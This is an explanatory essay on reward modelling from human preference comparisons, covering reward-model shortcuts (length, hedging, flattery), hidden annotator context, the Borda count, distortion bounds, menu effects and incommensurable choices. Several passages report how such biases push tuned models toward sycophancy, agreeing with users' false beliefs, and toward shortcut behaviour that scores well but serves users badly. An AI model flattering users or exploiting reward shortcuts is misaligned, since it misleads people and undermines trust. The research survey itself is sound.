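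Training still ends with one set of weights. If both weights start at zero, the standard training method raises them in proportion to how much each quality differs within the pairs. Here the differences are equal, so both weights end at 1. But if the network represents length on a larger scale, so that its difference is 3 units while the difference in accuracy is still 1, the weights end at 0.2 for accuracy and 0.6 for length, and the short, accurate response wins with probability 0.17. A real network is far more complicated, but the example shows how a quality that is easy to detect can account for most of the difference in score even if no annotator cared about it.

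Something similar happens in CoinRun, a video game used in reinforcement learning research. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) reports that the coin is always on the right during training, so agents can learn to run right instead of to get the coin. Both goals earn full reward as long as the coin stays there.

### What more varied comparisons can recover

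The strongest reply is that more comparisons can resolve the ambiguity in the example without asking anyone for a reason. Annotators only need to compare accurate, short responses with less accurate, long ones. If they choose the more accurate response 88% of the time, the weight on accuracy minus the weight on length must be 2. The two weights also add up to 2, so the weight on accuracy is 2 and the weight on length is 0.

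Market researchers use this approach in conjoint analysis. They show people products whose price, weight and battery life vary independently, and infer from their choices how much each attribute matters. The statistics are closely related to those of reward modelling. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that marketing researchers widely use random-utility models, the family that includes the Bradley-Terry model.

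The varied pairs don't have to be common. If the more accurate response is the shorter one in only 5% of 10,000 comparisons, those 500 labels are enough to estimate a choice probability of 0.88 to within about 3 percentage points. In a model this simple, the effects of accuracy and length are impossible to separate only if the more accurate response is always the longer one.

Developers already build some pairs around a chosen difference, so they know why one response was preferred. In *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, Lambert describes prompting a model once with an added instruction, such as to respond only in lowercase, and once without it. A program checks which response follows the instruction, and that response becomes the preferred one. Lambert reports that in narrow domains such pairs can work better than judgements of overall quality.

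A reward model also starts as a language model trained on a great deal of text in which people call things accurate, rude or helpful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves suggest that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words. *SparseRM* (2025) supports this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into features that people can try to name. It lists the ten features of a Gemma model most useful for a test of truthfulness, and four of them concern whether a statement is correct. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) similarly reports features for factual accuracy and ethical considerations that become active on responses people prefer. These findings show that the relevant concepts are available to the model, though GPT-4o wrote the feature descriptions in the second study and may have made the features sound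 tidier than they are.

The pretrained model's value biases may differ from the annotators' priorities. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines ten leading public reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. It describes an earlier test of two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data. When scoring answers to a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

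The pattern held across the ten reward models. Among their ten highest-scoring words, Gemma-based models had on average five about relationships and none about individual achievement or freedom, while Llama-based models had 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement or freedom. The researchers found the same difference in the original language models, and it persisted when they trained new reward models on identical data. One-word answers are unlike ordinary responses, so it's unclear how much this matters in practice. But the result shows that pretraining determines some preferences that the labels leave open, and that these preferences vary with the language model the developer picked.

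### Who decides which comparisons to collect

Edelman and colleagues answer the appeal to varied comparisons in a footnote. There are infinitely many possible comparisons, so somebody has to choose a tiny subset, and they argue that choosing well requires a theory of what people value. To find out whether someone has integrity, for example, we might ask whether they would tell the truth when a lie would be kinder, or keep a promise under pressure. But we would only know to ask that if we already understood what integrity is.

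In conjoint analysis, the researcher chooses the attributes before anyone makes a choice, then uses the choices to estimate how much each attribute matters. If the effects of 20 attributes simply add up, 20 suitably different types of pair are enough to find the weights. If the attributes can also interact, there are another 190 combinations of two to consider. For instance, brevity may be a virtue in an answer to a factual question and a fault in a tutorial. The researcher can't tell from the labels which of these interactions to include.

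Still, the researcher doesn't need a full theory of value, only a list of qualities that might matter, because a model fitted to the choices will give a weight near zero to those that don't. Someone who later notices that a tuned model rambles can add length to the list and collect new pairs. But a missing quality causes no visible error in the training data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, warn that overlooking even one of many factors can lead to unexpected and undesirable behaviour.

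Correcting for one quality at a time can also shift the problem to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when reward models rely on several correlated features, suppressing one makes tuning push harder on the others. It identifies agreement with the user and expressed confidence as the features most likely to replace length when a developer corrects for it.

### Shortcuts in reward models

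Researchers have documented such shortcuts for years. In 2022, Tien and colleagues found that irrelevant features made a system more likely to learn the wrong reward from preferences. Optimising the learned reward then produced behaviour that scored well on it but badly on the true one. Work on language models first focused on length, because the chosen responses in preference data sets tend to be longer. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models did barely better than chance in the hardest setting of RM-Bench, a later test that controls for style.

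More recent measurements show that the problem has changed but not gone away. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older public reward model and four others at or near the top of a public leaderboard. For school mathematics problems, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded correct answer of about 477 words, more than twice as long. The older model could not distinguish the correct answer from the wrong one when their lengths were similar, but usually chose the correct answer when it was padded.

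Several of the newer models had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that ordinary reward models gave longer answers lower scores in mathematics.

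All five models also penalised answers that expressed uncertainty. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, every model preferred the one stated without hedging.

To measure agreement with the user, the researchers kept only questions that each reward model got right on its own, then added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The reward models favored the wrong answer on 24% to 63% of these questions. The older model had the highest rate, but one of the newer ones reached 58%.

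The researchers then tried to remove each bias by deleting the matching direction from the model's internal activity. This reduced the biases for length and hedging with little loss of overall accuracy. It did not work for agreement, because reducing support for wrong suggestions also reduced support for correct ones or caused other losses. Most of these tests used questions with known answers. The researchers measured only the reward scores and did not tune language models on them to see how behaviour would change.

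### Telling missing reasons from real tastes

A reward model may favour long or flattering answers because annotators really do like them, in which case it has learned their taste correctly. A shortcut in the model therefore doesn't prove that the labels were misleading. Researchers can find out what people prefer by showing them pairs that differ in only one respect and seeing which response they choose.

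In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features of responses one at a time. They had a language model rewrite responses to add one feature, such as jargon, while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses per feature, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the response scored higher by each of four reward models trained on a popular public data set. On average, the two differed on 39.4% of pairs.

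They then took existing pairs in which neither response had the feature, rewrote the rejected response to add it, and trained the reward models further on these new pairs.

| Feature added | Disagreement with human majority | Change after extra training, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Lists in place of prose | 12.6% | +4.7 |
| Flattery and agreement | 40.6% | +3.8 |
| Length | under 50% | −3.4 |
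| Jargon | over 50% | −17.1 |
| Vagueness | over 50% | −22.8 |

With only 100 pairs per feature, the three smaller changes may be chance. The large ones are more informative.

Jargon and vagueness look like cases of missing reasons. On both, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. In a sample of the training data, when only one response contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. A natural explanation is that jargon tended to accompany merits such as expertise, so the reward model learned to score jargon itself more highly. Adding pairs in which the better response had no jargon and the worse one did removed a good part of the error. The accuracy-and-length example lacked this kind of comparison.

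This result supports both sides of the dispute. The researchers reduced the error without collecting any written reasons, as defenders of comparisons would predict. But they chose the five features themselves, and no annotator judged the new pairs. The researchers assumed that the response with the added feature should lose, so the correction came partly from their own view of what makes a good answer.

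In the training sample, a response with a list beat one without 65.5% of the time, and people also tended to favour lists when nothing else differed. The reward models' scores mostly matched this preference. A developer who thinks chatbots use too many lists can't attribute this to the reasons missing from the labels, because the annotators wanted lists.

People chose the flattering response about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Bharadwaj and colleagues take this as a sign that the models mirror human tendencies. But the models disagreed with people on 40.6% of individual pairs. If people split evenly, a model that ignored their judgements would disagree with them on about 50%. The reward models therefore matched how often people chose flattery much better than they matched which flattering responses people chose.

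Other evidence suggests that annotators contribute to the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an analysis of existing human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. Some of this could be a preference for accuracy, since users are often right, but a reward model may then learn to reward agreement instead.

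Pairs in which the user is mistaken would distinguish the two explanations. If annotators choose the correction in those pairs, collecting more of them should teach the reward model to score corrections higher. If annotators choose the flattering response even when it is wrong, more labels will only teach the reward model their preference for flattery more precisely. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) claims that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. That is too strong, because annotators may choose the correction and the existing data may contain too few examples of it.

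Tuning can then make a small bias much larger, because it gives extra weight to responses with high scores. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that tuning increases agreement with a user's false belief if and only if agreeing responses get more of this weight, on average, than correcting ones. With light tuning, the condition is simply that agreeing responses have a higher average score.

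The size of the effect also depends on the starting model. Suppose responses that agree with a false belief all score 0.5 higher than responses that correct it, and τ is 0.5. A model that agrees half the time before tuning will agree 73% of the time afterward, while one that agrees 2% of the time will rise to about 5%. The risk is therefore greatest on questions where the starting model is unsure.

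Correcting a bias that annotators really have means overruling them, and a developer can't learn from the labels when to do that. Edelman and colleagues make this point about economists and philosophers who propose to "launder" preferences by discarding choices made through addiction or ignorance. Somebody has to decide what counts as a distortion, using standards from outside the preferences. Asking annotators to write down their reasons would help only if they noticed that flattery had swayed them.

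Overruling annotators can also be a mistake, because a preference that is a fault on one prompt may be reasonable on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues of two ways to stop reward models from favouring length. One balanced the lengths in the training data and the other scored length separately. Both weakened the link between length and reward, but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

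## Who judged, for what purpose and against which alternatives

Whether a preference is reasonable often depends on facts that a comparison label doesn't record. A doctor and a patient may want different answers to the same question about a drug, and an annotator who imagines the doctor asking may choose differently from one who imagines the patient. The choice can also depend on which other responses the annotator saw, which the label doesn't record either.

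### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not among the reward model's inputs. The annotator's identity is the clearest example, because developers usually pool labels from many people without giving the model data on who gave each one. The annotator's instructions are another example. Lapses of attention also count, so ordinary noise is a special case of hidden context.

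Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families. When the company asks for their preferences, most choose an answer that doesn't mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to give such information a low score. This saves the majority a little reading, while poorer students lose advice they need to pay for college.

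The researchers measured a similar effect in HH-RLHF, a public data set from Anthropic. For about half of the pairs, annotators chose the more helpful response, and for the rest they chose the less harmful one. A reward model trained on the whole set is not given the instruction each annotator received. The researchers trained one model on each half and a third on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

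| Training labels | Harmful answer scores above the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreaks. A harmful answer usually does more of what the user asked, so the helpfulness labels count in its favour. The pooled data don't indicate when harmlessness should matter more.

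### The Borda count

Suppose 60% of annotators value response A at 1 and response B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average value is 0.94 for B and 0.60 for A. But if everyone picks the response they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model scores A above B and tuning favours A. Each label counts the same, even though the majority only slightly prefers A and the minority strongly prefers B.

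With only two responses, the majority decides. With more, the deciding quantity is the Borda count, the average probability with which a response beats the others. It takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who put it forward as a voting rule in the 18th century. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if annotators judge all pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores rank responses by their Borda counts. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof:

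1. At the best fit, a small change in one response's score cannot reduce the loss. This is true only if the model's predicted win rate for that response, averaged over its rivals, equals the actual average, which is its Borda count.
2. The predicted average rises whenever the response's score rises, because the logistic function always increases.
3. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

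Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in the first step back to Zermelo. The table adds a third response, C, to the example. The 60% group ranks the responses A, B, C and the 40% group ranks them B, C, A.

| | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average value | Borda count | Bradley-Terry score, with A at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
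| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.24 |

B now has the highest score, although it beats A only 40% of the time. It beats C every time, which brings its average win rate to 0.70. In this case the Borda count correctly ranks the responses by average value. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring broad acceptability over strong support, which ranks polarising responses lower. Critics usually say it also favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

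Halpern and colleagues report that many developers reduce the labels for each pair to a majority verdict before training. Doing so here changes the result. Training on those verdicts ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. A wins both of its contests, so treating the minority's labels as noise moves it back above B into first place.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the 60% group claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall from 0.70 to 0.40 and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues raise this as a vulnerability, though exploiting it requires annotators who care about the final model and know roughly how others will vote.

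### Why labels cannot reveal the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count amounts to replacing each person's value for a response with its percentile among all the responses, then averaging the percentiles. A student who urgently needs the grant information can move it to the top of their own list, but no further. The Borda count therefore gives extreme preferences less weight than an average of values would. They note that this could also be a safeguard, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

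The two methods produce the same order if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The 60/40 example doesn't meet this condition, since people disagree far more about the value of A than of B.

No other way of processing the labels would solve the problem in general. Suppose the 40% group valued A at 0.9 instead of 0. Everyone would still make the same choices, so the labels would be identical, but A's average would rise to 0.96 and A would now be better than B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every deterministic method faces some case of this kind, even with unlimited labels on every pair. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem has a similar structure, but the missing information there is how much one developer cares about different prompts, rather than how much different people care about the same prompt.

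The Borda theorem also assumes that each response can have its own score, independent of the rest. A real reward model computes scores from shared features, and the resulting ranking can be worse than the Borda count's. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study scores that are weighted sums of fixed features. They prove that the Bradley-Terry fit can then rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second, which the Borda count never does. Training a whole network also changes the features, so their result shows what can go wrong with a limited model but doesn't establish what a large one usually does.

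### How much value the average user can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how bad the outcome can get. It defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average value any permitted model could achieve to the average value of the model the method produces. A distortion of 2 means that users could get, on average, half the value the best permitted model would give them.

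In this setting, each user assigns every response a value u between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses with some noise. The probability that a user prefers y to y′ is σ(β(u(y) − u(y′))), where β measures how decisively users choose. If users pick the worst response over the best 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

This noise helps, because people with strong preferences choose more consistently. At β = 4.6, the majority in the 60/40 example picks A only 61% of the time, because they find the two responses almost equally good, while the minority picks B 99% of the time. B then wins 63% of the comparisons, which is the right result. For A to win, the majority would have to pick it more than five times in six despite caring little about the difference. That can happen when the difference is trivial but obvious, such as a spelling error.

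Noise does not help enough to remove the problem. Suppose 19% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every pair then splits almost exactly 50 to 50, so the labels look like coin tosses and cannot identify the special response. Yet its average value is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. Gölz and colleagues use this construction to prove that when each user gives one label and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

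(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.34 at β = 4.6.

Ordinary reward modelling does worse than this limit. If the language model is free to move away from its starting point, the worst-case distortion at β = 4.6 is between 2.34 and its square, 5.5. If the model's drift is restricted, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues compare this with Nash learning from human feedback, which works directly with choice probabilities and needs no score. Its target is a model whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted model. The method's distortion never exceeds the 2.34 limit, whatever the starting model and however the developer picks the pairs.

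These figures are guarantees against the worst possible population, so they don't measure how much value real users lose. The exponential result also depends on a mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the starting model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly ordinary reward modelling can perform when the two match.

### When some pairs are more common than others

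The mismatch is a problem because the choice of pairs affects the scores. Halpern and colleagues state the Borda theorem in a more general form, in which each rival counts in proportion to how often the developer draws it for comparison. In the three-response example, A and B tie if the developer draws each of them twice as often as C. If the developer draws C even less often, A comes first, even though the annotators' values have not changed.

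Gölz and colleagues build their exponential case from comparisons in which responses a and b are almost always judged against a third response, c, which most users like best. A tiny minority loves b, so b beats c slightly more often than a does and gets a higher score than a. But the starting model almost never writes c, and the limit on drift from that model prevents tuning from making c common. Tuning therefore only shifts probability from a to b, although a is worth far more on average.

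*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests uneven pairs in a simulation. A robot arm pushes a cube past an obstacle, and a small language model predicts the probability of each of 12 outcomes. A program then picks whichever of two candidate outcomes is closer to the actual one. The actual outcome is the hidden context, because it depends on friction, delay and position errors that the model cannot observe.

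Most of the candidates came from the model's own predictions. In 107 of 153 conditions, the order of the best-fitting scores differed from the Borda order. Training also moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occurred in the given condition. An outcome that never happens can still win a comparison if its rival is further from the truth, and the Bradley-Terry loss treats each win as evidence that the outcome is likely. The shift also appeared when the researchers drew candidates uniformly.

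Another training method, which was given the program's rule for picking winners, used the same labels and put at most 1.4 points on such outcomes. The labels therefore contained the necessary information, but the Bradley-Terry loss failed to extract it. Developers can't copy this solution because they don't know the rule by which people judge responses. The study also involved no human preferences and used the model's outcome probabilities in place of a separate reward score. It confirms that uneven pairs can change the order, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with chatbot data.

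### Giving the context to the reward model

A developer who knows the relevant context can record it and add it to the reward model's inputs. In the two-response example, a model that receives the user's group as an input can score A higher for the majority and B higher for the minority. Each group then gets its favourite, and the average value is 1, higher than if everyone got B.

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who calls a value judgement basic if it is supposed to hold in all conceivable circumstances. They argue that many, perhaps most, comparisons of responses are not basic, because some extra fact about the user would reverse them.

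Their method first identifies a context and then judges the responses within it. They prove that the error in the score gap is at most the error the model would make if it knew the true context, plus the difference between its score gaps for the true and guessed contexts. A wrong guess therefore adds no error when the model's score gap is the same in both contexts.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote more than 20,000 examples for training a preference model that takes context into account. In each, changing the context reverses the preference. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The response that covers vitamins and history is preferred if the student is writing for a nutrition class, and the one that covers sales is preferred if the essay is for a business competition. People agreed with the intended answers in at least 95% of a small sample.

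The table shows how often their trained model, which has 7 billion parameters, agreed with the labels in each test.

| Test | Without context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Their data, context given as a criterion | 51.1% | 98.5% |
| Their data, context given as a scenario | 51.1% | 96.2% |
| Multifaceted Bench, context given as a system prompt | 51.7% | 78.7% |
| HHH, general preferences | 88.7% | 91.9% |
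| Reward Bench, general preferences | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, context guessed from the prompt and responses | 77.2% | 78.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, context inferred after seeing the user's choice | 77.2% | 90.9% |

The gains in the first two rows are large partly because the researchers designed the data to be ambiguous without the context. On Chatbot Arena, which is closer to ordinary use, a guessed context added less than one percentage point. The last row suggests that the right context could add much more, but it overstates the benefit because GPT-4 had access to the answer when it wrote the context.

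Giving a model the context does not guarantee that the model will use it. Pitis and colleagues instructed several models to look for bad responses and rate them higher. UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, still agreed with the original preferences on 71.9% of Chatbot Arena pairs. Their own model agreed on only 51.8%, but a model that followed the instruction should have disagreed on most pairs.

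More recent methods often supply the context as written criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) expresses the reward as a weighted sum of scores on criteria chosen for the prompt. *CDRRM* (2026) generates criteria for each prompt and presents them as a more transparent alternative to an ordinary Bradley-Terry score. Such criteria make the model's assumptions visible. But if another model writes them from the prompt alone, they can't add facts about the user that the prompt leaves out.

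A user's own choices can supply some of those facts. Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between responses as each user would. Their reward model predicted 52.8% of the choices without a profile, 63.7% with a profile that GPT-4 Turbo had inferred from two earlier choices, 76.2% with one inferred from 32 choices, and 80.3% with the true profile. These figures are probably optimistic, because real people are less consistent than a language model following a profile. Still, they show that ordinary comparison labels can reveal much about context if the data set records which ones came from the same person.

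Even with a perfect record of context, a language model that doesn't know which group a user belongs to has to weigh the groups against each other. Suppose each group picks its favourite 95% of the time. The score gap is then 2.9 in favour of A for the majority and 2.9 in favour of B for the minority, so an average weighted by group size favours A. The scores don't show how much a wrong answer harms each group, so the average favours A even if the harm to the minority is ten times as great.

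### Is the prompt already the context?

Defenders of the simple format can reply that the reward r(x, y) already depends on the prompt x. A developer can put the user's profession, purpose and earlier messages into x, and the same response will then get different scores for different users. Pitis and colleagues' own model still produces one score per response and adds only a longer input.

This reply is correct about the score, but it assumes that the prompt contains everything that matters. Pitis and colleagues treat the prompt as only a partial statement of what the user wants, and doubt that any prompt could be complete. The doctor and the patient may type the same question, and a reward model then has to give any particular response the same score for both of them, because its inputs are identical.

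The annotator's circumstances are even less likely to appear in the prompt. Someone labelling another person's question brings their own expertise and values to it, which the user's messages would not reveal. Adding information about the annotator to the input would help the model explain past labels, but the developer would still have to decide whose expertise and values should apply for a new user.

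### Choices that depend on the alternatives

The prompt also leaves out the other responses the annotator saw. Under Luce's axiom, known as independence from irrelevant alternatives, those responses do not affect the odds of choosing A over B. If the axiom holds, the chance of choosing A from any set is e^(r(A)) divided by the sum of e^r over the options in the set. The Bradley-Terry formula is the case with two options.

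The economist Gérard Debreu objected to the axiom in a 1960 review of Luce's book. In his example, a person chooses a recording of a Debussy quartet over a recording of a Beethoven symphony 60% of the time. A second recording of the symphony then becomes available, by the same orchestra under a different conductor, and the person likes it exactly as much as the first. Luce's formula reduces the chance of choosing Debussy from 60% to 43%, even though the second Beethoven recording gives the person no reason to want Debussy less.

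*RLHF and IIA* (2023) applies the same objection to text, where any message has many near-equivalents. Suppose a person is equally likely to prefer the word "dog" or "cat". Adding "feline" as a third option should not make them less likely to choose "dog", but under the axiom the probability of "dog" falls from one half to one third. The paper argues that reward models built on the axiom can give language models an incentive to produce undesirable messages.

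Sen describes a different kind of dependence. A polite guest declines the last apple in the basket but takes an apple when there are two. The second apple reasonably changes the guest's choice between taking the first and taking nothing, because taking the only apple would deprive somebody else. We can make the choices consistent by describing the options as "the last apple" and "one of several apples", but then the description of an option has to include what else was in the basket.

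The decoy effect is harder to defend as good judgement. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the standard experiment, which Huber and colleagues introduced in 1982. People choose between two products, one better and the other cheaper. The experimenters then add a third product that is worse in every respect than one of the two, but not than the other. People become more likely to choose the product that clearly beats the decoy. Similarly, an annotator choosing between a short answer and a thorough one might become more likely to choose the thorough one after seeing a third that is longer than the thorough answer but less complete.

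### What pairs reveal about larger sets

Comparison labels cannot test Luce's axiom directly, because each choice involves only two options. Suppose one person, offered the words "dog", "cat" and "feline", chooses each with equal probability. Another first decides between a dog and a cat, then picks a word, so they choose "dog" half the time. Both split 50 to 50 on every pair, so no number of pairwise labels would distinguish them.

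Pairwise results limit the possible three-way results if each choice comes from a ranking that doesn't depend on the options on offer. Anyone who picks "dog" from all three words must also rank it above "cat", so the chance of choosing "dog" from the three cannot exceed its chance of beating "cat". It could be anything from 0 to 50%. This limit no longer holds under the decoy effect, where adding an option can make another option more popular.

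Adding a near-copy of a response can change the scores even when every annotator has a fixed ranking. In the earlier three-response example, suppose C is a copy of B with a small typo instead of a poor response. Everyone prefers B to C, the 60% group still likes A best, and the 40% group still likes it least, so the labels and scores are the same as before. Without the copy, B would score below A, but adding it puts B above A. The copy scores 1.24 below A, although its average value is almost as high as B's.

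*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports a reversal of this kind after actual training on synthetic preferences. With two options, RLHF gave almost all the probability to the majority's favourite. When the researchers added a third, RLHF gave almost all the probability to the other original option. Halpern and colleagues expect near-copies to be common in language-model data, because a model tends to word the same answer in many slightly different ways. The number of versions in the comparisons then depends on how the developer sampled them and does not reflect what people want.

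### Tests on AI systems and the case for ignoring the alternatives

AI systems that choose from a list also react to irrelevant options. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, choose between job candidates. Adding a candidate who was clearly worse than one of the others made the models more likely to choose that better candidate.

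*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a preregistered test of Jev, a decision model available as an online service. Jev sorted short messages into categories, and every added category shifted the odds between the correct label and its closest rival. For random or dissimilar additions, the gap between the two labels' scores shifted by at most 0.05 on average, enough to move a 50% probability to about 51%. Adding similar categories had a larger effect, which depended on their position in the list. Because this was a classification task, it is only indirect evidence about how AI judges compare responses.

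None of these studies tested the people who label responses. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues from older psychology that annotators often form a preference only when asked, especially on ambiguous or value-laden questions, and that irrelevant alternatives can influence that preference. Menu effects are therefore likely in human labels, but their size is unknown.

The best argument for ignoring these effects is that chatbot users usually see just one response. If a decoy influenced an annotator's choice, the developer should want to remove that influence from the score. Showing annotators only two responses at a time avoids decoys. The argument is weaker for choices like the one Sen's guest makes, where the alternatives change what it means to choose an option. A refusal may be reasonable if the only other response is dangerous, but it is needlessly unhelpful if a third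 response answers the question safely. An annotator who sees only the first two might choose the refusal, and the reward model will learn to score it highly from data that doesn't show a better response was possible.

Developers also mix judgements made against different sets of alternatives. InstructGPT's developers split rankings of up to nine responses into pairs for training. A preference between two of nine responses may reflect the influence of the other seven, but those seven are hidden context because the training data look the same as if the annotator had seen only the pair. *Pacos* (2023) shows that a model can predict preference reversals in real users' choices if its formula accounts for the whole set of options. To use such a model on responses, a developer would need to record which responses each annotator saw together.

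## Options that cannot be ranked: incommensurability and forced choice

An annotator may know who is asking, why, and what the alternatives are, and still be unable to say which of two responses is better. Most labelling tasks require a choice anyway, so the label records a preference the annotator did not have.

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces to fight the Nazis and staying at home to care for his elderly mother. The philosopher Kangyu Wang points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) that better information need not settle such a choice. The student could know exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer without him, and still find neither option better.

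Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. Someone who faces such a pair has incomplete preferences, meaning that they neither prefer one option nor are indifferent between the two. Standard decision theory rules this out with the axiom of completeness, which Whitfill and Slocum's theorem about comparison labels also assumes.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a parent's terminal illness. Response A gives the prognosis plainly and offers a little comfort, while response B offers a lot of comfort and very little detail. An annotator might think both answers are good and neither is better.

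### Telling a hard choice from a tie

An outsider can easily mistake an incommensurable pair for a tie, because the person has no preference in either case. Joseph Raz distinguished the two with the example of someone who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. But the improved legal career doesn't seem better either, so the original two are not equal.

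The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, by Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh, sets out the general argument. Here, A+ means a slightly improved version of A.

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, A+ would have to be better than B as well. It isn't, so they are not equally good.

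Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. R. Duncan Luce, whose choice axiom underlies the Bradley-Terry model, published a version about preferences in 1958, before Raz's example, and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

Uncertainty about the facts can also stop someone from choosing, but it goes away once they learn the facts. An annotator who doesn't know whether the prognosis in response A is correct can look it up. Annotators can also split evenly because they disagree with each other, with half firmly preferring A and half firmly preferring B, even though none of them finds the choice hard.

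Incommensurability is also a relation between options rather than between the values behind them. Wang compares preventing the Holocaust with having a piece of cake. The two benefits have nothing in common, but preventing the Holocaust clearly matters more. Whether two options can be ranked can depend on the criterion. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, two careers may be impossible to rank for the sense of purpose they offer but easy to rank for financial security. Similarly, an annotator who can't say which of two responses is better can probably say which is more informative.

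### Incomparability, parity or ignorance

Philosophers disagree about what follows from the small-improvement argument. Raz concluded that the two careers cannot be compared. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that such options can be compared because they are "on a par", a fourth relation beyond better, worse and equally good.

Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are so different that calling them exactly equal would also be a mistake. To show that they are still comparable, she imagines a long line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to the last sculptor. She thinks that one small step along the line can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must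 also be comparable to Michelangelo.

Chang's argument has the same form as the old puzzle about removing grains from a heap of sand. No single grain seems to make the difference between a heap and no heap, yet the heap eventually disappears. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that Chang's argument works only because "comparable" is vague, as "heap" is.

Chang thinks the difference between parity and incomparability has practical consequences. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005), she says it is plausible that nobody can justify a choice between incomparable options. If the options are on a par, however, choosing either can be reasonable.

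A minority of philosophers believe that for any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal, and that choices are hard only because we don't know which is true. On this view, Sartre's student doesn't know how to weigh his mother against his country, but a correct weighting exists. Others, including John Broome, think the word "better" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even if we count every hair, and some pairs of options may be borderline cases of "better" in the same way. Chang concedes that the small-improvement argument alone does not rule out vagueness.

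A forced label misreports the annotator's judgement whichever side of this dispute is right, but the explanation affects what a developer should do next. If annotators don't know the correct ranking, experts might find it, or annotators might with more time to reflect, but no further evidence will produce a ranking if the options are incommensurable.

### Why one number cannot represent the relation

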